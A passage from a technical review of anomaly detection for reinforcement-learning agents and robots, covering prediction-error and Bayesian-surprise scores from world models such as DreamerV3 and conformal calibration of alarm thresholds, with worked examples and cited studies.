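The block example supports the second explanation. If friction doubles at v = 1 while the force stays at 1, the one-step error is 2.5 standard deviations. A perfect model of the old dynamics, predicting 20 steps ahead, detects the change less well at first but overtakes the one-step prediction on the fourth step after friction doubles. By the twentieth step, its error is 0.64, more than ten standard deviations of the accumulated noise. But a learned network's own errors also accumulate over 20 steps and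 can cancel this advantage.

Predicting Δ steps ahead need not delay the alarm by Δ steps, because a monitor that makes a new prediction at every step can compare the first observation after the change with a prediction it made Δ steps earlier. Danesh and Fern, however, write that the delay is at least Δ steps, and their measured delays grew by about that much.

### Correcting the score for ordinary noise

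RIQN's score rises with noise in the environment as well as with a shift. Chobanov notes that when several next states are possible, most samples differ from the one that occurs, and their distances can raise the score above the threshold even though nothing has changed. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and a perfect model, the mean distance to the samples averages 1.13σ. This is 0.023 for the block and 0.113 in the noisier state from the previous section, where σ is 0.1. The second value is more than twice the 0.050 that doubled friction produces in the quiet state.

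The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which weather forecasters use to assess probabilistic forecasts, subtracts a term for the forecast's own spread. *Forest-based methods and ensemble model output statistics for rainfall ensemble forecasting* (2017) gives a form due to Gneiting and Raftery:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the observation, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and E denotes an average. A case with four samples shows the effect:

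| Step | Samples | Reading | Mean distance to reading | Half the mean distance between samples | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction doubled, quiet state | 1.02, 1.04, 1.06, 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.050 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| Clean, noisier state | 0.90, 1.00, 1.10, 1.20 | 1.05 | 0.100 | 0.083 | 0.017 |

The uncorrected score is twice as high for the clean step as for the changed one, but the subtraction reverses their order. The table averages distances over pairs of different samples, which *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) calls the fair version. The standard version also counts each sample's zero distance from itself, so it understates the spread by an eighth when there are eight samples.

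RIQN is well suited to the CRPS. According to *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022), the CRPS of a set of samples can be written as a sum of quantile losses. RIQN's training therefore already minimises it, apart from the smoothing of the loss near zero.

The correction is only partial because the CRPS of a perfect Gaussian forecast still averages 0.56σ on clean steps. That is 0.056 in the noisier state, which is higher than the 0.039 for doubled friction in the quiet state, so a single threshold would still produce more false alarms in noisy states. Division works better than subtraction here. The mean distance from the samples to the reading, divided by the mean distance between samples, averages 1 on clean steps in both states and is 2.2 for doubled friction. The divisor needs a lower limit because the ratio becomes unstable when the samples nearly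 coincide.

Neither version solves the bumper problem. With half the samples at −0.5 and half at 0.5, the CRPS is 0.25 whether the block passes through normally or stops abnormally. The distance to the nearest sample does separate the two cases, since it is 0 when the block passes through and 0.5 when it stops. Chobanov's own detector instead hides some observations within a short window and reconstructs them from the rest. A later observation can then reveal which way the block went, but the detector has to wait for it.

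### When the model adapts to the change

A model that uses history can also adapt to changed dynamics, so that its prediction error no longer reveals the change. Suppose engineers train it on many simulated blocks, each with a different friction coefficient. To predict well, it has to estimate the coefficient from recent transitions. Suppose it averages its estimates over the last ten. When friction jumps from 0.5 to 1.0 at v = 1, the first prediction is off by 0.05. The error falls to 0.025 five steps later and to zero after ten, although friction is still 1.0. If friction instead climbs to 1.0 over 100 steps with the velocity near 1, the error never exceeds 0.003, and a detector that thresholds the error would probably miss the change.

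RIQN's clean runs all had the same physics, so training did little to teach its networks to adapt to different physics. Clean data from a real machine, however, may include different loads and temperatures, and a recurrent model trained on that data can learn to adapt even if nobody intended it to.

In planning, the goal is to adapt to the change, because a planner predicts many steps ahead without new observations and an outdated friction value corrupts the whole plan. *ε-WM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for this purpose that keeps its main prediction networks fixed and corrects their outputs with a memory updated from each prediction error. In one example, a simulated robot arm picked up a payload while its joint friction changed, and one-step errors jumped to 4.3 times their previous level before falling. On another arm, whose motor strength also changed, they jumped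 to 31.8 times their previous level. Over 1,586 simulated lasting changes, the average error of predictions up to 40 steps ahead fell by 59.2 per cent within four steps.

A detector that relied on this model's errors would have only a few steps to catch the peak, and smoothing would make that harder. Mittag and colleagues raised AUROC by 0.040 by averaging scores over 20 steps, but such an average dilutes a surprise that lasts only four steps.

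Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, measured how much adaptation weakens a detector on a real robotic crane. In simulations that randomly varied motor strength, rotor inertia and payload, they trained a network to infer a summary of the crane's physics from 64 steps of history. A second network uses this summary, the history and the current action to predict the next state. The test set contained 80 normal runs, 40 in which something struck the payload or cable, and 120 in which one motor ran at 75, 50, 25 or 0 per cent of its normal speed.

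The second network's prediction errors gave an average precision of 0.90 when it received a fixed summary from normal operation, and 0.81 when the summary could adapt. A random signal scored 0.17. Average precision combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found, across all thresholds. With noisier measurements from cameras alone, the fixed summary scored 0.59 and the adaptive one 0.50. The network received the recent history with either summary, so even the fixed version could adapt to some extent.

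Beddow and colleagues also use the inferred physics as a score. They measure how far the current summary lies from its normal values and raise an alarm if either this distance or the prediction error is too large. With camera data, their best version reached an average precision of 0.77 using both scores, compared with 0.46 for prediction error alone and 0.69 for the summary alone. The summary worked best for motors at 75 or 50 per cent, which were within the range of the simulated training. Prediction error worked better for collisions and for motors that had nearly or completely stopped. The summary also identified the faulty motor in 88 per cent of cases, but its estimates took about 80 steps, or four seconds, to settle.

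Whether the alarm should adapt depends on which changes the operator considers normal. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) warns that a fixed detector can raise false alarms indefinitely after a harmless change in operating conditions, and recommends pausing detection while the detector retrains on the new conditions. Beddow and colleagues expect the same problem if a mobile robot moves onto different terrain. A robot that routinely carries payloads of up to 2 kg should adapt to any load in that range, but an inferred load of 5 kg should trigger an alarm even if the model predicts every movement correctly. For joint wear, which the detector should not treat as normal, the planner can use the adaptive model while the alarm compares each transition with the predictions of a copy fixed to the original physics.

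## Using a world model's surprise when the state is hidden

The detectors described so far score a few numbers, such as velocities or joint angles. A camera instead delivers thousands of pixel values, none of which is the block's velocity. The average absolute difference between the predicted and actual pixels of the next image can serve as a score, but it responds strongly to changes that don't matter and weakly to some that do.

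Suppose the camera produces greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, and the block appears as a white square of 4 by 4 pixels on a black background. If the block is one pixel from its predicted position, eight pixels are wrong and the average error is 0.002. Once it is four or more pixels away, the predicted and actual squares don't overlap and the error stays at 0.008. A lamp that brightens the whole image by 1 per cent of the full range produces an error of 0.01. Squaring the differences shrinks the lamp's effect, but a brightening of 10 per cent would still produce a larger error than any displacement.

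Prediction errors in a learned representation can work better than errors in pixels. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, which predicts a learned summary of the missing parts of a video instead of their pixels. Each test paired a normal video with a physically impossible one, such as one where a ball rolls behind a screen and never reappears. V-JEPA's error was higher for the impossible video in 98 per cent of pairs on one benchmark, and in 66 and 62 per cent on two others. A model that predicts pixels did only slightly better than untrained networks, although its training data also differed from V-JEPA's.

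These violations are far more blatant than a change in friction, and V-JEPA had no significant advantage over untrained networks on collisions. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) also found that the errors followed similar patterns over time in possible and impossible videos, so a verdict based on their average is sensitive to noise. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) tested models that also receive the agent's actions, and impossible transitions raised their errors by one to three orders of magnitude. But the paper warns against comparing these ratios between models, because a model with almost no error on normal transitions can have a very large ratio without having learned better dynamics.

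### Memory, prior and posterior

A world model is a forward model that learns an internal representation of its observations and makes its predictions in that representation. The best-known ones belong to Dreamer, a family of reinforcement-learning algorithms that train the policy on the world model's predictions. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. At each step its world model does the following:

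1. **Memory.** A recurrent network combines the previous memory, the previous code and the last action into a new memory, h. The code, z, is a compact description of one observation.
2. **Prior.** From h alone, another network predicts a distribution p(z | h) over the code of the next image.
3. **Posterior.** When the image x arrives, an encoder uses it together with h to produce a second distribution, q(z | h, x).
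4. **Update.** The model draws a code from the posterior. This code and the memory form the latent state, the model's internal summary of what it has observed so far, which the policy uses to choose the next action.

During training, a decoder also reconstructs the image from the latent state, which forces the latent state to retain information about the image. The memory can hold the block's velocity, which no single image shows.

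The score, known as Bayesian surprise, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior to the posterior. It is the average of ln(q/p) over codes drawn from q, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For a one-dimensional code with a normal prior N(μₚ, σₚ²) and posterior N(μ_q, σ_q²),

surprise = ln(σₚ/σ_q) + [σ_q² + (μ_q − μₚ)²] / (2σₚ²) − ½.

With a prior of N(0, 1) and a posterior of N(2, 0.5²), the surprise is 2.32 nats. If the posterior is N(0, 0.5²), the mean stays at the prior's best guess, but the surprise is still 0.32 nats because the image has halved the standard deviation. DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 use categorical codes, in which each variable takes one of a fixed set of classes, but informative images raise their surprise in the same way.

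This effect can be as large as the effect of a real change. If the model is exactly right, its average surprise on clean steps equals the information the image provides about the code, which is ln(σₚ/σ_q) for normal distributions. An image that narrows the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 gives 0.69 nats on average, and one that narrows it to 0.1 gives 2.30, almost as much as the two-unit jump above. This could happen whenever the block comes out from behind a screen. If something covers the lens, a well-trained posterior should stay close to the prior, so the surprise stays near zero even if the friction has doubled.

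If the distributions are normal, a detector can correct for this by scoring only the shift in the mean and dividing its square by σₚ² − σ_q², the variance that the shift should have on clean steps. This score averages 1 on clean steps for any camera. It is 0 for the posterior at 0 and 5.3 for the posterior at 2, a score that about one clean step in 48 would reach. Categorical codes have no mean, so a detector that uses them would have to learn from clean runs how much surprise is usual in each situation.

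### A bound in place of a threshold

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, proposed an alarm rule that avoids a fixed threshold. They argue that tuning a threshold requires some idea of the changes to come, while a detector should handle changes that nobody anticipated. Their rule compares the surprise with a limit that the world model recalculates at every step. To get this limit, they run the model again with an empty memory, h₀, once with the current image and once without it. They consider a step normal if

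KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] ≤ KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)] − KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ q(z | h₀, x)].

The left side is the surprise. The right side measures how much closer an estimate from the image alone comes to the full posterior than one that uses neither the image nor the history. In a well-trained model, the memory should predict the code well enough to keep the surprise below this limit.

In the example above, suppose the empty-memory prior is N(0, 3²), and the image alone gives a distribution with the same mean as the full posterior and a standard deviation of 0.6. When the posterior is N(0, 0.5²), the surprise of 0.32 is below the limit of 1.28. When the posterior is N(2, 0.5²), the surprise of 2.32 exceeds the limit of 1.50 and triggers an alarm. The limit can be negative if the image alone gives a distribution far from the full posterior. A negative limit always triggers an alarm, because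 the surprise is a KL divergence and can't be negative.

The limit is less well justified than an ordinary calibrated threshold. Its derivation assumes that training has reduced the surprise to exactly zero and that the model can represent the true distributions. On real clean steps the surprise is above zero, so the derivation doesn't bound the false-alarm rate. The paper calls the rule a useful approximation "rather than a strict mathematical guarantee". Because the rule has no threshold, the operator also can't accept more false alarms in return for a shorter delay.

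Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the rule with DreamerV2 in MiniGrid (small grid worlds), four Atari games and four simulated bodies observed by camera. They trained each agent in the normal environment, froze it and then changed the environment. One comparison method, PP-MARE, decodes the prior and the posterior into images and averages the pixel differences. They tuned its threshold for each environment. The table shows selected results. AUROC is calculated from the raw surprise and the delay from the alarm rule.

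| Change | What changed | AUROC, surprise | AUROC, decoded images | Delay in steps, surprise | Delay in steps, decoded images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, friction, smaller | Physics | 0.96 | 0.94 | 17.3 | 2.4 |
| Walker, friction, larger | Physics | ≥ 0.99 | 0.96 | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| Humanoid, friction, smaller | Physics | 0.75 | 0.85 | 59.8 | 17.3 |
| Humanoid, friction, larger | Physics | 0.85 | 0.82 | 18.8 | 8.1 |
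| Cartpole, joint damping, smaller | Physics | 0.78 | 0.40 | 20.2 | 110.8 |
| Cartpole, joint damping, larger | Physics | 0.77 | 0.45 | 25.0 | 94.5 |
| Quadruped, joint damping, smaller | Physics | 0.51 | 0.45 | 89.8 | 49.1 |
| Quadruped, joint damping, larger | Physics | 0.51 | 0.42 | 112.9 | 52.9 |
| Walker, noise in observations, smaller | Sensor | 0.57 | 0.41 | 17.6 | 50.9 |
| Walker, noise in observations, larger | Sensor | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.5 | 21.1 |
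| Freeway, cars turn black | Appearance | ≥ 0.99 | ≥ 0.99 | ≤ 0.01 | 1.8 |
| Boxing, both fighters look the same | Appearance | ≥ 0.99 | 0.86 | ≤ 0.01 | 5.4 |

Over the eight physics rows, surprise has an average AUROC of about 0.76, compared with 0.66 for the decoded images and 0.55 for RIQN, Danesh and Fern's detector. Its scores range from near-perfect for changes in friction under the walker to chance level for changes in the quadruped's joint damping. The chance-level score could mean that the detector missed an important change or that the change barely affected the quadruped's gait.

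Surprise reached at least 0.99 in all four Atari tests that altered only appearance. Zollicoffer and colleagues count these detections as successes because they define novelty to include visual changes. They would be false alarms for a detector of dynamics shifts, and the results suggest that surprise responds more readily to changes in appearance than to changes in physics.

The friction results also suggest that the rule makes poor use of the surprise score. For the walker's smaller friction change, surprise separated altered from clean steps well, but the rule took 17 steps to raise an alarm. With a tuned threshold, the decoded images gave an earlier alarm in all four friction tests, although their AUROC was usually lower. A threshold on the surprise itself, set on clean data, might therefore work better than the bound.

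In return, the rule's false alarm rate was at most 0.01 in every environment tested, while RIQN's averaged 0.28 on the simulated bodies and 0.31 on Atari. The paper doesn't say whether these rates are per step or per episode, so the rate per episode could be much higher.

Zollicoffer and colleagues isolated the effect of sparse coverage in a grid world with a door between the agent and its goal. They disabled the goal and counted a transition as novel only if the agent interacted with the goal. The detector was right on 49 per cent of transitions. It often raised an alarm when the agent saw the door from the far side, a view that was possible in training but that the policy had learned to avoid. After they trained an agent from both sides of the door, accuracy rose to 91 per cent.

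The score also tends to be high in the first few steps of an episode, because the memory starts out empty. A monitor should ignore those steps or use a separate threshold for them. Whether the method works, and how well, depends on the type of world model. On three changes to Freeway, a transformer-based model achieved an AUROC of only 0.68 to 0.88, while DreamerV2 reached at least 0.985. Diffusion models that generate the next image directly have no latent prior and posterior to compare.

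### Surprise as a test of the sensors

Several of the same researchers later used surprise to decide which sensors to trust. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) tested DreamerV3 agents in CARLA, a driving simulator, and Safety Gymnasium, a set of navigation tasks with hazards. They corrupted the agents' inputs with noise, glare, brightness jitter, colour fringes, blocked regions and delayed images. Surprise rose with the intensity of the noise. None of these driving and navigation tests changed the physics.

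Their method calculates the surprise from each sensor alone, then masks sensors one by one, starting with the most surprising, and keeps the combination that produces the least surprise. They trained the world model with randomly missing sensors so that masking would not itself be surprising. As the number of failed sensors in CARLA rose to five, the resulting agents generally kept more of their performance than the alternatives did, though at least one sensor always worked.

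This procedure could backfire after a dynamics shift. If the friction has changed, every working sensor's observations will contradict the world model, and the method will favour whichever input agrees most with the outdated prediction. For example, it could rate a stuck camera as more reliable than one that shows the car sliding.

For agents with one sensor, the researchers' main method avoids part of this problem. It reconstructs the image using an empty memory and rejects the image if the error is more than five standard deviations above its normal average. Because the memory is empty, the test checks whether the image looks familiar, regardless of whether the model predicted it at that moment. Running this test alongside the surprise score could help identify the cause of an alarm. A familiar image that is surprising given the history suggests changed dynamics or sparse coverage, while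 an unfamiliar image suggests a change in the camera or the scene.

They also tried using surprise to decide which images to reject, and compared this with a classifier trained to recognise Gaussian noise. With 75 per cent of images corrupted, the agent that used the classifier had an average driving score of 572 under Gaussian noise but −578 under glare. The agent that used surprise scored 242 and 100 respectively. Scores varied widely between runs, but the agent that used surprise did better under most types of corruption that the classifier had not been trained on.

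A small additional experiment did alter the environment's behavior in Crafter, a survival game, by making cows attack like zombies and some enemies look harmless. Masking surprising inputs improved performance there too, but the experiment measured game scores and did not test whether surprise could distinguish a change in behavior from a change in colors.

### Decoding the prediction

A detector can also turn a world model's predictions back into observations and compare them with the sensor readings. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2025) does this with DreamerV3. At every step, the model predicts the next 16 observations and rewards. The score is the average absolute error between these predictions and the real values, calculated once those values have arrived. Most of the tests used numerical observations,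 such as positions and velocities, which avoids the pixel problem.

All their experiments changed physics or applied a force. When they raised gravity by 50 per cent, a simulated walker dropped to its knees, and the error rose each time it fell. They also tripled the gear ratio of a robot arm's elbow while the arm was holding a ball in place. The average error more than doubled, from about 0.4 to 1.0. But it had reached about 1.5 earlier in the same episode, while the arm was picking up the ball normally, so a single threshold high enough to avoid a false alarm during the pick-up would have missed the faulty elbow.

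They also pushed a simulated spacecraft observed by camera and hit a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick, and both events produced clear errors. The paper presents individual runs and gives no AUROC or false-alarm rate, so it shows that the errors can be visible but not how reliably a detector would find them. Domberg and Schildbach report that the average error did not reveal some other changes, although the errors for individual variables often did.

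Suppose a detector averages the errors of 12 independent, equally noisy variables, and one error rises by five standard deviations. The average rises by only 1.4 of its own standard deviations. Monitoring each variable separately would catch the change, but 12 tests produce more false alarms than one. If the errors are normally distributed, a threshold of three standard deviations would have to rise to about 3.7 to keep the overall false alarm rate the same, which is still well below five.

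Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, used similar errors to decide when a robot should start retraining. Their detector triggers when the average observation error or the reward error is more than three standard deviations from its rolling mean. They tested it in two simulations, halving the gear ratio of a random joint in the walker and slowing three actuators in one leg of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to a third of their speed. The detector reacted quickly in both, but on ANYmal the signal was a drop in reward, and many deployed robots could not measure their reward.

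The most informative test used a real model car. Observation error surged when the policy was moved from simulation to the car, as expected, because many things changed at once. After the car had adapted, Domberg and Schildbach put socks on its rear wheels to reduce friction. The car sometimes spun in corners, and its reward fell by about 20 per cent. The average observation error barely changed, although the error in angular velocity had a clear peak.

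### New observations with familiar codes

Surprise can also fail if the encoder discards the evidence of a change. The encoder must represent a new image using the codes it learned in training, and if it outputs the code that the prior predicted, the surprise is zero. The decoded prior and posterior will also look alike, so PP-MARE has the same weakness. Comparing the decoded image with the real camera image can reveal what the encoder discarded, but this comparison is subject to the pixel problem.

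In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car that never entered a certain region. When they used the model to predict a drive into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe position elsewhere. The predicted code looked normal because the model had replaced an unfamiliar outcome with a familiar one.

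They then used several scores to warn of unsafe states, with thresholds calibrated on the same clean data. A score based on the predicted code's frequency identified 56 per cent of unsafe states. Using the frequency of the code and action together raised this to 87 per cent, and using disagreement within an ensemble of next-code predictors raised it to 95 per cent. The car's physics never changed, so these figures measure how well the scores detect sparse data coverage.

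*Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces a related failure to how a world model uses actions. The researchers trained DreamerV3 on collision-free drives around an obstacle. The data included many positions near the obstacle but little variety in steering there, because most other steering would have caused a crash. The model therefore predicted nearly the same next code whatever the steering. A score based on the distance to familiar codes stayed below its threshold however far they changed the steering. Ensemble disagreement sometimes fell, because all the members made the same mistake.

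They also derived a condition under which this must happen. Suppose changing an action by d moves the true next code by at least d but the predicted one by at most 0.2d. Suppose also that the prediction for the familiar action is off by 0.02, that the score rises by no more than the predicted code moves, and that it can rise by 0.1 before triggering an alarm. Then every action between 0.4 and 0.5 away from the familiar one has a prediction error above 0.3 but triggers no alarm.

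These scores fail partly because they don't use the outcome. The surprise score uses it, so it can reveal the error once the next image arrives, if the encoder retains the difference. The alarm would still be due to sparse coverage, because the car's response to steering has not changed.

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, use the same kind of score to improve planning. They train an autoencoder on the codes of the training images and use it to reconstruct each code the world model predicts. A large reconstruction error suggests that the plan leads away from the training data, so the planner adds the error to the objective it minimizes. In simulations of a robot handling grains, rope and cloth, this reduced the distance to the target shape from 0.391 to 0.362 for grains, from 1.394 to 1.014 for rope and from 9.228 to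 5.372 for cloth.

Each average covers only five scenes, and the main results use the best penalty weight tried for each task. With a different weight, the result for grains was worse than without the penalty. The experiments did not change the physics or appearance of the environment. Like ensemble disagreement, the score does not use the outcome of each action, so it could detect a change in the cloth's stiffness only indirectly.

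### Harmless visual change and small divergences

Surprise can react strongly to a harmless visual change, such as turning the cars black in Freeway. In some tests, this reaction improves the score. *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026) evaluates surprise on videos from outdoor robots with four alterations. Sudden jumps in position and reversed time break the motion, while a jump in brightness and a swap of colours affect only appearance. A model can therefore score well by reacting to lighting, so a dynamics-shift detector needs separate results for each type of change.

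Dreamer's training does little to prevent such reactions. As *VIGOR* (2026) points out, DreamerV3 trains the prior and posterior to agree for the same image, but does not explicitly encourage the encoder to give the same code to two versions of a scene that differ only in appearance. *VIGOR* adds a training objective to do so. A simpler measure is to include varied lighting and colours in the clean runs. With either method, the encoder should not learn to ignore visual details that reveal the dynamics, such as the shine of a wet road.

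DreamerV3's training can also hide small changes. One loss term trains the prior to predict the posterior, and a weaker one trains the posterior to be predictable. The weaker term encourages the encoder to leave out details that the memory can't predict, and a subtle change may appear only in those details. Both terms also have a floor of 1 nat, called free bits. Once the surprise falls below this floor, training stops reducing it and focuses on reconstructing the observations. Hafner and colleagues introduced the floor to stop the model from learning codes that are easy to predict but contain little information.

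A small dynamics shift can go undetected because its surprise stays below this floor. Suppose a camera measures the block's velocity with a standard deviation of 0.027. An exact model's prior then has the same standard deviation, and its average surprise on clean steps is 0.35 nats. If friction doubles at v = 1 and the camera reads 1.00 instead of 1.05, the surprise is 0.53 nats. Training treats both values as equally good, so a real network might have a surprise of 0.9 nats on ordinary steps and give no useful signal when friction doubles. Each update corrects only half of the error, so if the force stays at 1 and the readings stay at 1.00, the exact model's surprise passes 1 nat on the second step and levels off at about 1.65.

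A detector should therefore use the surprise without the floor, although this can't restore precision that the prior never learned. It may be better to freeze the encoder after training and fit a separate forward model to the codes from clean runs. Seo and colleagues trained their ensemble this way, with the Gaussian likelihood and no floor. They used only the disagreement among its members, but a detector could also compare the ensemble's predictions with the codes that follow to get a standardised error for detecting dynamics shifts.

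## Setting the alarm threshold with quantiles and conformal calibration

A score triggers an alarm when it exceeds a threshold, so the choice of threshold determines how many clean steps cause false alarms. If the block's prediction errors are exactly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.02, an engineer can calculate that 1 per cent of clean errors will exceed 0.0515 in magnitude. A learned model's errors are rarely exactly Gaussian, so taking the threshold from the scores in the calibration set is safer.

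Split conformal calibration turns these scores into a threshold with a known false-alarm rate. It works with any forward model and any score:

1. Fit the forward model, then leave it unchanged.
2. Score the n transitions in the calibration set and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a false-alarm rate α and calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.
4. Use the kth smallest score as the threshold, and raise an alarm when a new score exceeds it.

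With 999 clean scores and a target of 1 per cent, k is 990, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score. If the next transition is also clean and the 1,000 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, apart from ties. It exceeds the threshold only if its rank is 991 or higher, which has a probability of 10 in 1,000. This argument doesn't depend on how good the model is, but a poor model produces larger clean scores and therefore a higher threshold, so the detector misses more changes.

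Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express the same rule as a p-value. If higher scores mean more anomalous data, the p-value is (1 + k)/(n + 1), where k is how many of the n calibration scores are at least as high as the new one. At α = 0.01, an alarm is raised when the p-value is 0.01 or less. They stress that the guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, while an engineer has only one. If the scores are independent, about nine in ten calibration sets of 999 scores give an actual false-alarm rate between 0.5 and 1.6 per cent. They also derive stricter p-values whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90 per cent, but these can make outliers harder to detect.

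The 1 per cent false-alarm rate applies to each step, so a clean episode of 1,000 steps produces about ten false alarms on average. If the scores are independent, only about one such episode in 23,000 has none.

### Calibrated intervals for the next state

A threshold on the raw prediction error puts an interval of the same width around every prediction, although some states are noisier than others. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, allow the width to vary by starting from quantile regression, the training method behind RIQN. If 10 per cent of clean outcomes may fall outside the interval, the network learns the 0.05-quantile and the 0.95-quantile of the next velocity, q_lo and q_hi. Each calibration transition then receives the score

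E = max(q_lo − y, y − q_hi),

where y is the velocity that actually followed. The score is negative inside the predicted interval and positive outside it. Split conformal calibration finds the threshold Q for these scores, and the final interval runs from q_lo − Q to q_hi + Q. A new velocity lies outside this interval exactly when its score exceeds Q, so the argument from ranks applies again.

At v = 1 and u = 1, the exact quantiles for the block are 1.017 and 1.083. An overconfident network might predict 1.03 and 1.07, which would leave 32 per cent of clean readings outside the interval. If it makes the same mistake in every state, calibration gives a Q of about 0.013 and restores the correct interval. The reading of 1.00 after friction doubles lies outside the corrected interval. In a simulation with uneven noise by Romano and colleagues, calibrated quantile intervals had an average width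 of 1.99, compared with 2.91 for fixed-width intervals. Both methods covered about 91 per cent of outcomes.

However, the guarantee holds only on average over states, and Q is the same in all of them. Suppose the block spends a tenth of its time in the noisier state, where the standard deviation is 0.1, and the network's intervals are half as wide as they should be in both states. Calibration then gives a Q of about 0.019. Overall, 10 per cent of clean readings still fall outside the adjusted intervals, but the rate is 8 per cent in the quiet state and 31 per cent in the noisy one.

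A state with several variables needs one combined score, because testing each variable separately would increase false alarms. The detector can divide each variable's E by the width of its predicted interval, then use the largest result as the score to calibrate.

*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026), which concerns planning with learned dynamics, tries to make calibration more local by giving more weight to the scores most relevant to the current state and action. The guarantee then weakens by an amount that depends on how much the score distribution at the weighted calibration points differs from the one at the new point. Reweighting can help in a noisy region with plenty of clean data, but it cannot supply scores for a region the clean runs never reached.

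### Why the steps of an episode are not exchangeable

Neighbouring steps of an episode share the same conditions, so their order and grouping do carry information. Suppose the block's track is dusty in half of all clean episodes, which raises the standard deviation of the noise from 0.02 to 0.03. If all 999 calibration scores come from one dust-free episode, the threshold is about 0.0515, and 8.6 per cent of steps in a dusty episode exceed it. Calibrating on a dusty episode instead sets the threshold so high that there are almost no alarms in dust-free episodes. Averaged over the four combinations of calibration and test conditions, the false-alarm rate is about 2.7 per cent instead of 1, because the 999 scores sample the track's condition only once.

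The engineer can calibrate the threshold on whole episodes instead of individual steps. With 99 clean episodes, the engineer keeps the highest score from each. For a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent of episodes, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these maxima, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. A new clean episode triggers an alarm only if its maximum exceeds this threshold, which happens 5 times in 100 on average. The steps within an episode can depend on each other in any way, as long as the episodes are exchangeable.

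*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) proves such a bound for a monitor that measures how much a robot's planned actions change from one decision to the next. The monitor adds up these changes over the episode, so its final total is also its maximum. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) also calibrates on whole trajectories, for a planner that has to allow for errors in a world model.

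Controlling false alarms over whole episodes requires a higher threshold, which lengthens the detection delay. For clean episodes of 1,000 steps with independent errors, the block's threshold rises from 0.0515 to about 0.081.

Whole episodes are also hard to collect, and many experiments use very few. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent, averaged over calibration sets, requires at least 19 clean episodes. With exactly 19, the threshold is the largest of the 19 episode maxima. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19. The guarantee holds on average, but about one in seven sets of 19 gives a true false-alarm rate above 10 per cent. With 99 episodes, about one set in 40 does.

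*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used seven clean runs of a two-armed robot for calibration and seven for testing, and aimed for 15 per cent false alarms. Over 32 random splits, its main score classified 87.9 per cent of clean test runs correctly, plus or minus 17.0 percentage points. The small number of runs is enough to explain that spread. If the threshold is the largest of the seven calibration runs' maximum scores, the expected figure is 87.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 16 points.

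Episodes also have to be comparable. A longer episode has more chances to produce a high score, so a threshold set on 200-step episodes will be too low for 1,000-step ones. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) trims its videos to equal length for this reason. A machine that runs continuously has no natural episodes, so an engineer would have to divide its operation into shifts or hours, and neighbouring periods may still resemble each other. Some scores are also regularly higher at certain points in a task. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses a threshold that varies over the episode while still bounding the chance of any false alarm in a successful run.

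Smoothing or accumulating scores makes small but lasting changes easier to detect. After friction doubles, averaging ten signed errors leaves the mean near −0.05 but reduces the standard deviation from 0.02 to 0.0063. Smoothing delays detection while the window fills, and the calibration must use episode maxima of the smoothed score. Evidence can also accumulate across episodes. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a test that ranks each new score among all scores so far to get a p-value, then multiplies together a function of each p-value, such as 2(1 − p). If the data are exchangeable, the product has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. Five episodes in a row with p-values near zero would raise it from 1 to almost 32. Other ways of combining p-values can raise too many false alarms, because p-values from one calibration set depend on each other.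 Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's standard method, applied to three times as many new points as calibration points, has a false-alarm rate of 20.5 per cent instead of the nominal 5 per cent.

### A detector that claims to guarantee detection

All the guarantees so far concern clean data. Prashant and colleagues claim that conformal calibration can also guarantee how often their detector catches anomalies. They train an ensemble of five conditional variational autoencoders on transitions under a fixed policy. Each network reconstructs the next state, conditioned on the current state but not the action. The score is the mean squared reconstruction error.

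Prashant and colleagues calibrate the detector by running the policy for M more steps in the training environment. Each step gives five errors, one per network, and they sort all 5M errors from smallest to largest. For a chosen δ, the threshold is the error at position 5Mδ. The detector flags a new transition only if all five of its errors reach this threshold. They state that this guarantees the detector catches a share 1 − δ of anomalies.

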